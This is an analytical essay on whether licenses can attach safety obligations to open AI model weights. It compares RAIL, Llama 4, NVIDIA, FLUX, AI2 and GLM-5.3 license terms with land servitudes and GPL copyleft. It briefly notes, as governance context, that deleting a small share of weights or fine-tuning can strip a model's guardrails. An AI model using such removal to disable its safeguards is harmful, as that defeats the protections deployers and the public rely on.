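# Attaching Safety Obligations to AI Model Weights Through Licenses

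## Model weights, licenses and obligations that follow a thing

Developers that publish a trained AI model often attach a license to it. Many of these licenses require little more than a copyright notice. Others forbid certain uses, such as weapons development, or require safety measures, and they require anyone who redistributes the model to apply the same terms. The RAIL initiative, which has promoted such terms since 2019 under the name Responsible AI Licenses, counts a license as one of its own only if it restricts uses and requires every later user and distributor to accept at least the same restrictions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, found that licenses allowing open use were losing share, mainly to licenses with acceptable use policies.

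Such terms are meant to create a safety obligation that stays with the model as it passes from one holder to the next. Property lawyers have tried to do this with land for centuries, and programmers have done something similar with software since the 1980s. Whether it can work for a model depends partly on what kind of thing a model is.

### Weights and the ways of copying them

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe them as arrays, often of billions of numbers, that determine how the model turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To train a model, the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts better. Running the model also requires inference software, a separate program that carries out the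 arithmetic, but anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite that program easily. Controlling a model therefore mostly means controlling its weights. A model is open-weight if its developer offers the weights for public download, however strict the license, and closed if the developer keeps them and answers requests over the internet.

Model weights are a file, and a copy works as well as the original. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Someone who gives away a copy also keeps the original, unlike someone who hands over a car or a field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of AI risks, concludes that nobody can recall weights after a public release. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere.

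Many people who download a model also change it. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists four relations that a new model can have to its base model: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which changes its weights from w to w + d. An adapter stores the change d in a small separate file, which the user loads alongside the original model. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number, and the licenses of those models may conflict. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. At half a byte per weight, the 14-gigabyte file shrinks to 3.5 gigabytes. Hugging Face recommends publishing quantized versions for people with limited computing power.

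Distillation needs no access to the existing model's weights. A developer sends the model a large number of questions, records the answers and trains a new model on them. The new model may behave much like the old one, but comparing their weights would reveal no copying because none of the old weights went into the new model.

All of these methods produce what lawyers and licensors call a derivative model, but the limits of that category are unsettled. The license for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, covers distillation as well as fine-tuning. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the term could cover much more than it does for software code, including a model's outputs or a system in which several models work together.

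Chains of derivative models can get long. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivative models over five generations. Only 18 of them came directly from IBM's model, so an obligation that stopped at the first recipient would not cover the other 128.

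### Ownership, permission and contract

Someone who buys a paperback owns the physical book and can lend, sell or burn it. The author still owns the copyright, which is a separate right to stop other people from copying the text. Similarly, owning the hard drive that holds a file of weights does not determine who, if anyone, has the right to stop others from copying the file.

A license is permission from a rights holder to do what would otherwise infringe its rights. A contract is an exchange of promises that binds people because they agreed to it. A model license with use restrictions is meant to be both. It permits the recipient to copy and modify the model, and it records the recipient's promise not to use the model in certain ways. Either part can fail without the other. The permission has legal effect only if the developer had a right to refuse it, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that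 developers have such a right in weights. The promise doesn't depend on that right, but it binds only a recipient who actually made it.

That last requirement limits every contract. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), an employee had agreed to take disputes to private arbitration, and the employer tried to hold a federal agency to that agreement, though the agency had never signed it. The State Bar of Michigan quotes the Court's answer: "It goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty."

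A property textbook on Open Casebook uses a land sale to show why a contract doesn't bind later owners of a thing. Abigail wants to pay her neighbor Beatrice for a promise not to use Beatrice's land in some way. Beatrice could then sell the land to Clara, who has made no promise to Abigail and received nothing from her, so under contract principles Abigail has no claim against Clara. Even before any sale, Abigail has little reason to pay for a promise that Beatrice can escape by selling.

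Property rights, unlike contract rights, bind people who have not agreed to them. Merrill and Smith's *What Happened to Property in Law and Economics?* (2001) identifies the defining feature of property as the right to exclude "the world", meaning a large and indefinite class of people, from a thing. Lawyers call such a right *in rem* (against a thing) and a contract right *in personam* (against a person). The law is correspondingly stricter about what can count as a property right than about the terms of a contract. Van Houweling's *The New Servitudes* (2008) summarizes Merrill and Smith's explanation for this. Two people can make their contract as unusual as they like because few others need to read it, but when property rights are unusual, everyone who buys or uses that sort of asset has to check for surprises.

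An obligation runs with an asset when it binds each later holder because they hold the asset, even if they never agreed to it. The general term for such an obligation on land is a servitude. Van Houweling gives the example of an agreement not to block a neighbor's satellite dish. If the agreement is a servitude and not just a contract, it binds both the person who made it and whoever buys that person's house, and the next owner of the neighbor's house can usually enforce it.

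*Running Covenants and Public Policy*, a law-review article, separates two puzzles in that example. The first is how a person can enforce a promise made to somebody else. Modern contract law can explain this, since people can transfer their contract rights, and a contract can give rights to a third-party beneficiary, an outsider whom the parties meant to benefit. The second is how a promise can burden a person who neither made it nor consented to it, which contract law cannot explain. The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy concludes that landowners who want a lasting restriction must make it a property interest, because a generation later a court may well refuse to enforce an agreement when neither side in the dispute was a party to it.

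*Contract-wrapped property* (D'Onfro, 2024) reports that for nearly two centuries the law has allowed restrictions on land that bind later owners, but with few exceptions has not allowed them on movable goods. Companies have increasingly tried to get the same result through contract terms, first in software licenses and then on goods that contain no software. Van Houweling regards software licenses that aim to bind every user in a chain of distribution as servitudes in all but name. A model license with the same aim fits her description.

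Model licenses that are meant to carry use restrictions to later holders rely on a flow-down clause, which requires each recipient to impose the same terms on the next. This is weaker than an obligation that runs with the asset, because each transfer needs its own agreement. If one recipient forgets or chooses not to include the terms, the holders after that recipient have not agreed to them.

### Why attach the duty to the model

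The obvious alternative is to put the duty on the developer, through a published safety policy or an agreement with a government. But the developer can rewrite its policy, or move the model to an affiliate that never signed the agreement. It can also sell the weights, or go bankrupt and have a trustee sell them to the highest bidder. A duty attached to the model is meant to survive all of these events by binding whichever company ends up with the weights.

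Open-weight models provide a second reason, besides corporate change, for obligations to follow the weights. After release, the developer no longer controls how the model runs. The provider of a closed model can correct a fault for all its users at once, but, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install an update. Safeguards inside the weights are also fragile. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which deleting three percent of a model's weights removed its safety guardrails. Only the people who hold copies can keep the safeguards in place, and a duty on the developer alone does not bind them.

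There is also a good case against attaching obligations to weights. A developer has an address, money and a reputation, while the holder of a copy may be anonymous or live in a country whose courts will not help. A license term is also unlikely to deter someone who plans to attack a power station. If these obligations do any good, it will probably be among businesses that host models or build products on them, since these have something to lose and lawyers who read the terms.

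### An example and five questions

Suppose developer A releases the weights of model M. The license bans attacks on infrastructure and requires anyone who runs M to use a safety filter, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It also contains a flow-down clause. Four other parties then come into contact with M or with A.

| Party | What it does | How it got the model | What it agreed to |
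|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trains M and releases the weights | Made it | Nothing about its own conduct; it wrote the terms for others |
| B | Fine-tunes M and publishes the result | Downloaded M from A's page and accepted the license | A's terms, including the duty to pass them on |
| C | Hosts B's version and sells access over the internet | Received it from B with the terms attached | The same terms, in an agreement with B |
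| D | Runs M on its own computers | Downloaded it from a mirror site that had dropped the license | Nothing |
| E | Buys A | Acquired M along with the company | Nothing about M beyond what A already owed |

B and C are ordinary businesses in this market. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) reports that open model licenses frequently let outside firms fine-tune a model, run it commercially and host it anywhere. D is ordinary too. Henderson and Lemley observe that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licenses, whether or not they have the right to. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects and found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and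 colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models labeled with a permissive license and found that 95.8% did not include the license text. Their sample left out models with use restrictions, so the figure is evidence of careless habits but doesn't measure how often safety terms disappear.

Any device that is supposed to make A's terms stick has to answer five questions.

1. What right supports it? A needs a copyright, some other property right, a contract or a statute behind its terms. Without one of these, the ban on attacking infrastructure is only a request.
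2. How does it come to bind the next holder? B accepted the license before downloading. D accepted nothing and saw nothing, so only a rule of law that reaches strangers could bind D.
3. Who can enforce it? If C switches off the filter and a customer uses the service to attack a water company, the water company suffers the loss, but it has no agreement with anyone in the table. A may not care to sue. Once E owns A, E decides.
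4. What does a breach cost? A court might order C to stop, or award A money, or treat C's permission as lost. A gave M away for free and may struggle to show that it lost any money.
5. When does it end? A ban on attacks could sensibly last as long as anyone uses M. A duty to run one particular filter could be pointless in two years, and E might want to release everyone from it sooner.

Three existing devices already address how obligations can follow a thing. One is copyleft, a license method familiar from free software that lets people share a work or a modified version of it only under the same license. Henderson and Lemley explain that its force comes from copyright, because a person who ignores the terms loses permission to use the work.

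An equitable servitude is a restriction on property that courts enforce against later owners who knew or should have known of it. English judges created it in *Tulk v. Moxhay* (1848) by making the buyer's notice of the restriction the test and dropping the older requirement that the original parties be landlord and tenant.

A conservation easement is a restriction on land, such as a ban on building, that a statute authorizes and that binds every later owner. The easement holder, a land trust or public body, has the right to enforce it without owning any land nearby.

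## What model licenses require of users

The license in the example above combined a ban on attacking infrastructure with a duty to run a safety filter. Real model licenses contain many bans but few duties to act. They often also contain commercial terms unrelated to safety, such as a special agreement for large companies or a duty to display the developer's name.

Some license terms ban uses of a model, such as weapons work, while others require users to do something, such as run a filter. Users can comply with a ban at no cost by doing nothing, but violations will probably happen in private, so they are hard for outsiders to detect. Running a filter costs money every day, but an outsider can check whether the filter is there.

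### Bans on uses

In a 2020 paper, Danish Contractor and colleagues proposed that developers use RAIL licenses to set enforceable limits on what others do with their AI. The RAIL Initiative counts the 2022 license for BLOOM as the first open license written specifically for a machine learning model. BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind BLOOM, then adapted it into a general license called OpenRAIL-M. "Open" here means that anyone may reuse the model free of charge, even commercially, if they observe the restrictions.

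Those restrictions are in Attachment A, whose thirteen items ban breaking the law, harming minors, harassing people, impersonating them without consent and predicting who will commit a crime, among other uses. Spreading false information breaks the license only if the user's purpose is to harm others. A use that discriminates against a legally protected group breaks it even if the discrimination is unintentional. The ban on medical advice depends on neither purpose nor effect, so a hospital would break the license by using a model to interpret a patient's results, even if it had tested the model thoroughly.

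Attachment A does not mention weapons, hacking or infrastructure. The preamble's examples of risk are racial discrimination and the misuse of sensitive information. Someone who used the model to attack a water company would violate only a general item, such as the ban on breaking any law. That attacker would already face prison, and the developer might also have a claim under the license.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) more closely addresses the dangers that concern people who work on catastrophic risk. It bans malware, weapons development, espionage, and activities covered by American laws on biological and chemical weapons. It also bans much harmless work, because nobody may use Llama 4 for military purposes or to operate critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery, however carefully they do it. Users also must not "allow others to use" the model for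 any banned purpose. For a company like C in the example, which sells access to a model, that may mean a duty to monitor its customers, although the policy does not require any particular monitoring.

Other developers ban different uses. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License*, for an image generator, bans military, surveillance and biometric uses. The *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), bans military weapons, military surveillance and real-time biometric identification by police in public places. AI2 separately lists an "expectation" that people will not use its models to cheat in school. A company that combines models from several developers therefore has to check each license, because one may ban work that another allows.

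Meta forbids users to intentionally remove safety measures or enable functions that Meta has disabled, and Black Forest Labs has a similar term. A user who does not modify the model complies with both terms, and neither requires the user to add a safeguard that the model lacks.

### Duties to act

Paragraph 7 of BigScience OpenRAIL-M requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". This duty is meant for faults discovered after release, when the developer can no longer recall the weights. The paragraph also reserves the licensor's right to restrict misuse remotely and to update the model electronically. These remote powers have little practical effect, because a model on a user's own computer has no connection to the licensor unless someone builds one, and the license does not require that.

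The RAIL Initiative explains that BigScience included the duty to update with critical failures in mind, in which a new version would fix a dangerous fault. Some developers objected that the text could make them pay to adopt every new version, even a worse one. The objection was reasonable, since paragraph 7 doesn't distinguish a safety fix from any other release. OpenRAIL++-M, a later variant, deletes the duty. A duty that applied only after the licensor had announced a dangerous fault would have met the objection and kept something like a recall.

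Attachment A also bans users from generating or spreading content without disclosing that a machine generated it, which amounts to a duty to label it. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the variant written for image generators such as Stable Diffusion, drops this item and the ban on impersonation. It therefore imposes no general duty to label fake photographs, which image generators are well suited to making.

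Meta also phrases its duties as bans on failing to act. Users must not fail to report child sexual abuse material, to check ages where the law requires it, or to tell end users about "any known dangers" of their AI systems. This last duty goes beyond obeying the law, but it gives companies a reason not to test their products, because they would have to disclose the dangers they found. The policy doesn't require testing. Meta asks people to report violations of the policy but doesn't require them to.

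None of these terms requires a user to keep a safeguard working. NVIDIA came closer in its Open Model License, which it revised several times. The conditions for use in the June 2024 version did not mention guardrails (NVIDIA, 2024). Under a 2025 version, anyone who bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail in the model automatically lost all rights under the license. In October 2025, NVIDIA added an exception for users who had a "substantially similar" guardrail appropriate to their use (NVIDIA, 2025). This exception brought the clause close to a safety obligation, because users could replace the original safeguard but had to keep comparable protection.

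The exception matters to a company like B, which fine-tunes models. Suppose B trains a model on medical records and then finds that it answers dangerous questions it used to refuse. B has reduced the efficacy of a guardrail, which the clause covers regardless of intent. B could have lost its license under the earlier wording without noticing. The October wording could let B keep it if B has a filter that blocks the same questions, although the license does not specify who decides whether the filter is similar enough. Both versions apply only to guardrails that NVIDIA supplied, so neither would require anything of users if a model was released without any.

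Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* allows use of the model only if the user either runs filters against unlawful or infringing content or has the output reviewed before passing it on. The company's original license for FLUX.1 [dev] required neither. Version 2.1 also requires users to disclose that AI made or altered the output wherever the law requires it. The company's *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require paying customers to choose between filters and review as well.

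In the model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, a related model, the company points users to filters in its code repository and warns that it may approach known deployers at random to verify that filters or manual review are in place. Version 2.1 of the license gives the company no right to inspect anyone's system, but it does let the company end the license at any time by giving notice, so a deployer that refused to answer would risk losing its license. Random checks can't reach deployers the company doesn't know about, such as people running a copy privately at home.

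This is the closest real equivalent to the filter duty in the example, but the license sets no error rate and requires no test, so a weak filter might satisfy it. It also covers only content that is illegal to make or share, such as abusive images, not the wider range of dangerous help that a language model could give.

Both FLUX licenses impose a broader duty in the section that limits Black Forest Labs' liability. Anyone who uses the model where a failure could cause serious injury must adopt procedures that keep people reasonably safe even if the model fails. This duty covers the whole system around the model and would suit a hospital or a factory. But the licenses forbid commercial and production use, so most hospitals and factories could not use the model for such work under them. The clause's location suggests that the company wrote it mainly to protect itself from lawsuits.

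Before releasing a model derived from one of AI2's low-risk models, a user must send AI2 a Derivative Impact Report or similar information about the new model's intended uses, which AI2 may publish. To encourage candor, the license ends immediately for anyone who sues another party over information in that party's report. In its license overview, AI2 describes its form as a few short questions that take a few minutes, and calls it a good-faith tool that relies on users' honesty. The reports could help trace which models come from which, a serious problem when lineages run to five generations. They give little evidence of safety, because a developer can describe an intended use without testing the model for any other.

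A more demanding item in AI2's list of bans forbids fully automated decisions unless the user has done the necessary checks and installed technical and administrative safeguards that follow industry best practice. The user chooses the safeguards, and the standard changes as practice improves, so the license would not keep requiring a filter that has become obsolete. But the standard is vague, so a court would have to determine what best practice was at the time.

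AI2 also matches its terms to risk in a way the other licenses do not, by sorting its releases into three levels. Users may redistribute low-risk models and share modified versions of them. For medium-risk models they may share only modified versions. For high-risk models they may share neither, which is meant to prevent the models from passing to later holders.

The texts also differ in how easily a user can lose the permission.

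| License | What ends the permission | What the user must then do |
|---|---|---|
| BigScience OpenRAIL-M | No general termination clause; suing over patents in the model ends the patent license | No stated duty |
| Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) | Meta may end it after any breach | Delete the model and stop using it |
| NVIDIA, October 2025 version | Weakening a guardrail without a similar one in place ends it automatically | No stated duty to delete |
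| Black Forest Labs, version 2.1 | Any breach ends it automatically; the company may also end it at any time | Stop using and distributing the model and its derivatives |
| AI2, low risk | AI2 may end it if a material breach continues 30 days after notice | Delete all copies and stop using derivatives that violate the bans |

AI2's 30-day period for fixing a breach suits a missing notice better than an attack in progress. The Black Forest Labs license is too harsh on minor breaches, because it ends automatically whether a user forgets an attribution notice or turns off the filter. AI2 can also penalize users without going to court. If it ends a license because a user broke the bans and did not fix the breach, it may publicly name that user as a violator. A business with a reputation to protect might fear this more than a claim for money.

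### Commercial terms and the GLM-5.3 security review

The Llama 4 license combines commercial and safety terms. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before release must ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta may refuse. Anyone who distributes the model must display "Built with Llama", and a distributed model trained on Llama's outputs must have a name beginning with "Llama". Its acceptable use policy withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people domiciled in the European Union and companies based there. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* had the same user threshold and also made an acceptable use policy part of the agreement.

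The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a license, included on the *Kimi-K3* release page, whose special terms are all commercial. A company that sells access to language models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using the model commercially if the company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. The license's only rule about conduct is that users must obey the law.

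Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 25, 2026, with a similar clause, but one that requires a security review. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reproduces the clause. It applies to a company if the company or any affiliate runs a model-hosting business and their combined revenue exceeds $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. Such a company "must pass Z.AI's security review" before it uses the model or anything derived from it commercially. Z.ai is to determine the scope and method of the review "reasonably".

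Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), a news report from deeplearning.ai. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card (2026) reports that the model's hacking skills developed faster than the company expected. On ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.3 completed 105 of 869 tasks within a two-hour limit, compared with 29 for its predecessor.

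On paper the clause is the strongest safety term in any of these licenses, because a company has to satisfy Z.ai before it starts. But the clause leaves almost entirely open what Z.ai will review, which could be how a host detects hackers among its customers or something else. It also doesn't provide for a second review if the host later changes its system. Z.ai may have a commercial interest in the result, if it sells access to the model itself and competes with the companies under review. A rejected company could dispute the meaning of "reasonably" in court, but the word doesn't tell companies in advance what they must do to pass.

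The threshold is also a poor measure of danger, since a hosting company with $50 million in revenue and no monitoring needs no review but could serve hackers just as well as a much larger one. noze's *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on the release, concludes that for anyone except the largest cloud companies the license works like the MIT license, a short permissive software license. It also describes two exemptions, one for finished products with the model built into specific features and one for services that only relay requests to a model hosted elsewhere. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has the plain MIT license, with no review clause. By September 2 people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the larger model.

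A company that wants to comply may not know whether the clause applies to it because, as Brand and Lambert point out, the license does not define "affiliates". A small hosting company partly owned by a very large one might or might not count. The Chinese text uses a term for affiliated parties that Chinese law defines, but the English text has no such definition to rely on.

Z.ai's clause closely resembles Kimi K3's. Both apply to the same kind of business, count affiliates' revenue and use a twelve-month period, but Z.ai's threshold is 500 times higher, and its clause requires a review instead of a separate agreement. This suggests that Z.ai adapted a commercial clause to a safety purpose, which would explain why the review requirement depends on revenue. A clause designed for safety from the start would more naturally depend on what the host lets its customers do.

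### The split of 2025 and 2026

Use restrictions spread quickly after 2022. Stable Diffusion came with a RAIL license, and the licenses for the 2023 language models Llama 2 and Falcon banned some of the same uses, though Falcon's list was shorter. In 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that licenses with acceptable use policies were still gaining share among downloads.

Developers of new models were already moving to the MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses, which have no use restrictions. Both are permissive, but Apache 2.0 is longer and also covers patents. Brand and Lambert trace the change to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had a custom license for its V3 model and then chose MIT for its reasoning model R1. Many Chinese developers followed in 2025 with MIT or Apache 2.0. Google and Meta switched to Apache 2.0 in 2026, so the company with the most elaborate acceptable use policy described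 here dropped use restrictions from the license for its newer open models.

In the same period, NVIDIA (2026) dropped the guardrail clause from its license. The new agreement, released in April, also no longer requires users to follow the company's AI ethics terms. It makes the permission irrevocable, whereas the October 2025 version allowed the license to end if a user weakened a guardrail. In May NVIDIA announced that future releases in four of its model families would use OpenMDW, a permissive Linux Foundation license written for models instead of software. Earlier models in those families do not automatically switch to it. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, a post on the project's blog (cross, 2026), reports 48 groups of releases under OpenMDW by the end of August, 30 of them from NVIDIA.

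AI2's licenses also did not last long with the OLMo language models, the first models AI2 planned to use them for. By September 2026 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, was presenting OLMo as an example of open source AI.

Meanwhile, some leading Chinese developers added restrictions. Besides Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, Brand and Lambert list MiniMax M3, which requires an agreement above a revenue threshold and bans certain uses, and Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model, which has a custom license. Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, a collection of notes on nonstandard licenses, records that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 added only a duty to display the model's name in July 2025, and that K3 added the agreement for hosting companies a year later. He also notes that the French company Mistral released Devstral 2 in December 2025 under terms that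 exclude any company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

Most of these new restrictions protect income. A developer that gives away an expensive model doesn't want a cloud company to earn the money from it, and a revenue threshold addresses that. The exceptions are MiniMax's bans, Z.ai's review and Black Forest Labs' filter duty. The duties to act that came closest to safety obligations have become rarer among large American developers, and the stricter Chinese licenses have mostly not replaced them.

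Competition probably explains much of this. Willison argued in April 2025 that Llama's license was becoming a liability because users could now choose comparable models from other developers. Brand and Lambert similarly expect the undefined term in GLM-5.3's license to discourage adoption. A safety duty burdens the user, while much of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise be harmed. If two models perform equally well, a company's lawyers will prefer the one without the duty. A developer that adds safety terms alone will therefore lose users, unless its model is clearly better or a law imposes the same duty on its rivals.

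### The open source objection

Use restrictions also conflict with open source principles, which many programmers hold for reasons unrelated to cost. Principle 6 of the Open Source Definition prohibits restrictions on fields of use, so an open source license cannot exclude weapons research any more than it can exclude medicine. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) bases its position on the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a work without asking the rights holder for permission. The article is mainly about developers that withhold training data and code, but the freedom to use a model without permission also rules out a license like OpenRAIL-M.

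A license restriction can remain in force after the reason for it is gone, as old restrictions on land sometimes do. The RAIL Initiative's own guidance illustrates this. Suppose a team takes a model whose license bans medical advice, corrects the weakness that made its advice unreliable, and wants to use it in a clinic. The ban still applies. Under the guidance, the team should contact the model's author, who can review the changes and grant a separate license. If the author has lost interest or the company no longer exists, the team has nobody to ask.

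Anyone who modifies a RAIL model has to keep its restrictions, so they cannot release the result under an open source license. A project that wants to remain open source must therefore avoid the model, even if nobody in the project would use it in a banned way.

The RAIL Initiative's guidance states in capital letters that its open licenses are not open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition. It calls them open because they let people reuse, adapt, share and sell a model for any purpose the license doesn't prohibit. The guidance adds that open source licenses were written for code and leave some doubt about how they apply to models and data, and that neither they nor Creative Commons licenses let a developer prohibit particular harmful uses. It says developers who think their model is unlikely to do harm can choose an open source license instead.

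That reply settles the argument about the word "open" better than the argument about use. Supporters of open source can accept that some uses of a model are terrible and still doubt that its developer should decide which ones. A legislature can debate a ban, define its terms and repeal it later, whereas the RAIL Initiative leaves the list of banned uses to each licensor and acknowledges that no list will cover every harmful use. The case for RAIL is strongest where the law does not yet address a danger and the developer knows more about the model than anyone else. It is weaker for bans on existing crimes, which make up a large part of the lists developers have written.

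## How copyleft binds the next user, and how model licenses copy it

Anyone who modifies a RAIL model has to keep its restrictions, much as copyleft makes people keep a free program's license. The GNU General Public License (GPL), a copyleft license, does this without asking each new user to sign or click anything. Model licenses have copied the rule more closely than the legal mechanism behind it. This difference matters most for someone like D, who downloaded a model from a mirror site that had dropped the license.

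### How the GPL reaches strangers

*GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) is the current version of the GPL. Its publisher, the Free Software Foundation, is a nonprofit that campaigns for people's freedom to run, study, change and share software. By default, copyright law lets only the owner copy, modify or distribute a program. The GPL gives everyone else permission to do so, on certain terms.

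Suppose Ana publishes a program under the GPL, and Ben improves it and gives his version to Carla.

1. Ben can receive and run Ana's program without accepting the license.
2. To hand out a modified version, Ben needs Ana's permission, which only the license gives him. By going ahead, he indicates that he accepts its terms.
3. The terms require Ben to put his whole version under the GPL, mark it as changed and supply its source code, the form of a program that people can read and edit.
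4. When Carla receives Ben's version, she automatically gets a license to Ana's code from Ana, even if the two have never been in contact. Ben doesn't have to make sure that Carla obeys it.

Even if Ben never agreed to the license, he has no other permission to distribute Ana's code, and distributing it without permission infringes her copyright. Jewitt and colleagues note in their 2026 audit that courts have treated open source terms as enforceable copyright conditions. If Ben breaks the terms and loses his permission, Carla keeps hers, because it came from Ana.

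Commercial software developers usually claim more than this in their licenses. Madison (2003), in *Reconstructing the Software License*, compares these licenses with the license for a school play. A high school that buys scripts of *Our Town* needs permission to perform the play, but it owns the scripts and can give them to another school. In a typical software license, the developer claims to own every copy of the program as well as the copyright, so that no copy can change hands without permission and the conditions follow each copy to its next holder. Madison finds the same framework in open source licenses and doubts that any legal theory fully supports it.

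The GPL doesn't need to claim that Ana owns Ben's copy, because Ben cannot send Carla the program over the internet without making a new copy. People usually share model weights the same way.

### Private use and network services

The GPL's duty to share begins when someone conveys the program, which means enabling others to make or receive copies. A bank can modify a GPL program and run it on its own computers without having to share the source code. This fits the license's purpose. The GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3* starts from the principle that software should not restrict its users.

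Someone who uses a program through a website receives no copy of it, so a company can offer a modified GPL program as an online service and keep its changes secret. The foundation's GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) closes this gap. A company that modifies an AGPL program and lets people use it over a network must offer those people the source code of its version. This duty doesn't apply if the company runs the program unmodified.

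Safety terms have to cover private use, because an attacker has no reason to publish anything and a filter is useful only while the model runs. BigScience therefore applied the restrictions in OpenRAIL-M to every use, including private fine-tuning and evaluation. The license also counts hosting a model over the internet as distribution, so a company that hosts the model would have to pass the restrictions on to its customers even if it had not changed the model. This goes further than the AGPL, whose network clause applies only to modified software.

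Copyright also provides less support for restrictions on use, because it mainly controls copying, modifying and distributing a work. To control what people do with a copy they already have, a developer needs a contract or a further argument. Madison describes software companies' argument that even ordinary use requires permission, because running a program copies it within the user's computer.

### How model licenses pass their terms on

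OpenRAIL-M relies mainly on a chain of agreements. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in whatever agreement covers it. They must also notify later users of the restrictions, give recipients a copy of the license and require their own users to comply.

Otherwise, B can choose different terms for its own version. For example, it could forbid customers to share the model, as long as it keeps the use restrictions. The GPL lets Ben charge Carla for a copy, but he can't forbid her to share it, because he must give her the same freedoms he received. OpenRAIL-M requires B to pass on the use restrictions, but not the freedom to modify and share the model.

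The two licenses also differ in where the next user's permission comes from. OpenRAIL-M lets recipients sublicense, so B can give C permission. The GPL forbids sublicensing because Ana's automatic license makes it unnecessary. OpenRAIL-M also contains something like a direct license, since it grants permission to "You", defined to include anyone who uses the model for whatever purpose. C could claim permission straight from A under that definition, but it doesn't establish that a person who never saw the license agreed to its restrictions.

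Meta's Llama 4 license is closer to the GPL in structure. It doesn't list sublicensing among its permissions, and a distributor has to supply a copy of Meta's agreement with the model, so the next user presumably makes an agreement directly with Meta. The GPL was deliberately written to work without a contract with each user. Meta's drafters evidently wanted one, since their agreement, unlike the GPL, treats anyone who uses any part of the model as having accepted it.

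Meta has changed the duty to pass on its license agreement since 2023. The Llama 2 license required anyone who made the model available to a third party to provide a copy of the agreement too. The Llama 4 license requires a copy "with any such Llama Materials". It is unclear whether a hosting company must give the agreement to customers who receive the model's answers but none of its files.

### The example under both methods

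Suppose A releases a model under a license that requires users to keep its safety filter on. As under the GPL, everyone who receives a copy gets a license directly from A. B gets the model from A and passes a copy to C. If copyright protects the weights, which is doubtful, C needs A's permission and has it only on A's terms. A can therefore object if C switches off the filter, even though C dealt only with B.

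D's position depends on how A wrote the license. If A followed the GPL and left private use free, D can run M without a filter, and A's terms matter only once D passes the model on. D can't then rely on the missing license, because without it D has no permission to distribute M. A could instead permit even the first download only for people who run the filter. D's copy would then infringe A's copyright, whatever D knew about the terms. Direct licensing can therefore reach D, but only if A restricts private use, which the GPL leaves free, and a court accepts that A has a copyright in the weights, since otherwise D needed no permission from A.

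Now suppose A relies on a chain of contracts, which doesn't require a copyright. A has an agreement with B, B has one with C, and C has one with its customers. If the operator of the mirror site also promised to pass the terms on, A has a claim against the operator for dropping them. But D promised nothing, and neither did anyone who later gets M from D. A clause that treats use as acceptance probably wouldn't help A, since courts generally don't hold people to a contract unless they had a reasonable chance to see its terms.

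Neither method binds E, the company that buys A, because E takes over as licensor from A and doesn't need permission. E would be bound if it had bought B instead. Under the GPL, a company that acquires a licensee's business and its copy of a program gets whatever license the licensee had, along with its terms.

### Which models count as derivatives

Flow-down duties also depend on how much a user can change a model before the original terms stop applying. The GPL leaves this to copyright law by defining a modified version as one that copies or adapts the original in a way that requires copyright permission. This keeps the license from claiming more than the law supports, but how clearly the definition applies to models depends on how clear copyright law is about weights.

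OpenRAIL-M defines a derivative as any modification of the model, any work based on it, or any other model made by transferring patterns from its weights, activations (the intermediate values it computes) or output so that the other model performs similarly. Meta's license applies to "derivative works" but doesn't define the term. A court would probably give it its copyright meaning, which would leave the same uncertainty as under the GPL.

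| Method | GPL | OpenRAIL-M | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Covered if copyright protects the weights | Covered as a modification | Probably covered |
| Merging | Covered if enough protected material remains | Covered, with no minimum share | Probably covered, but unclear for a small share |
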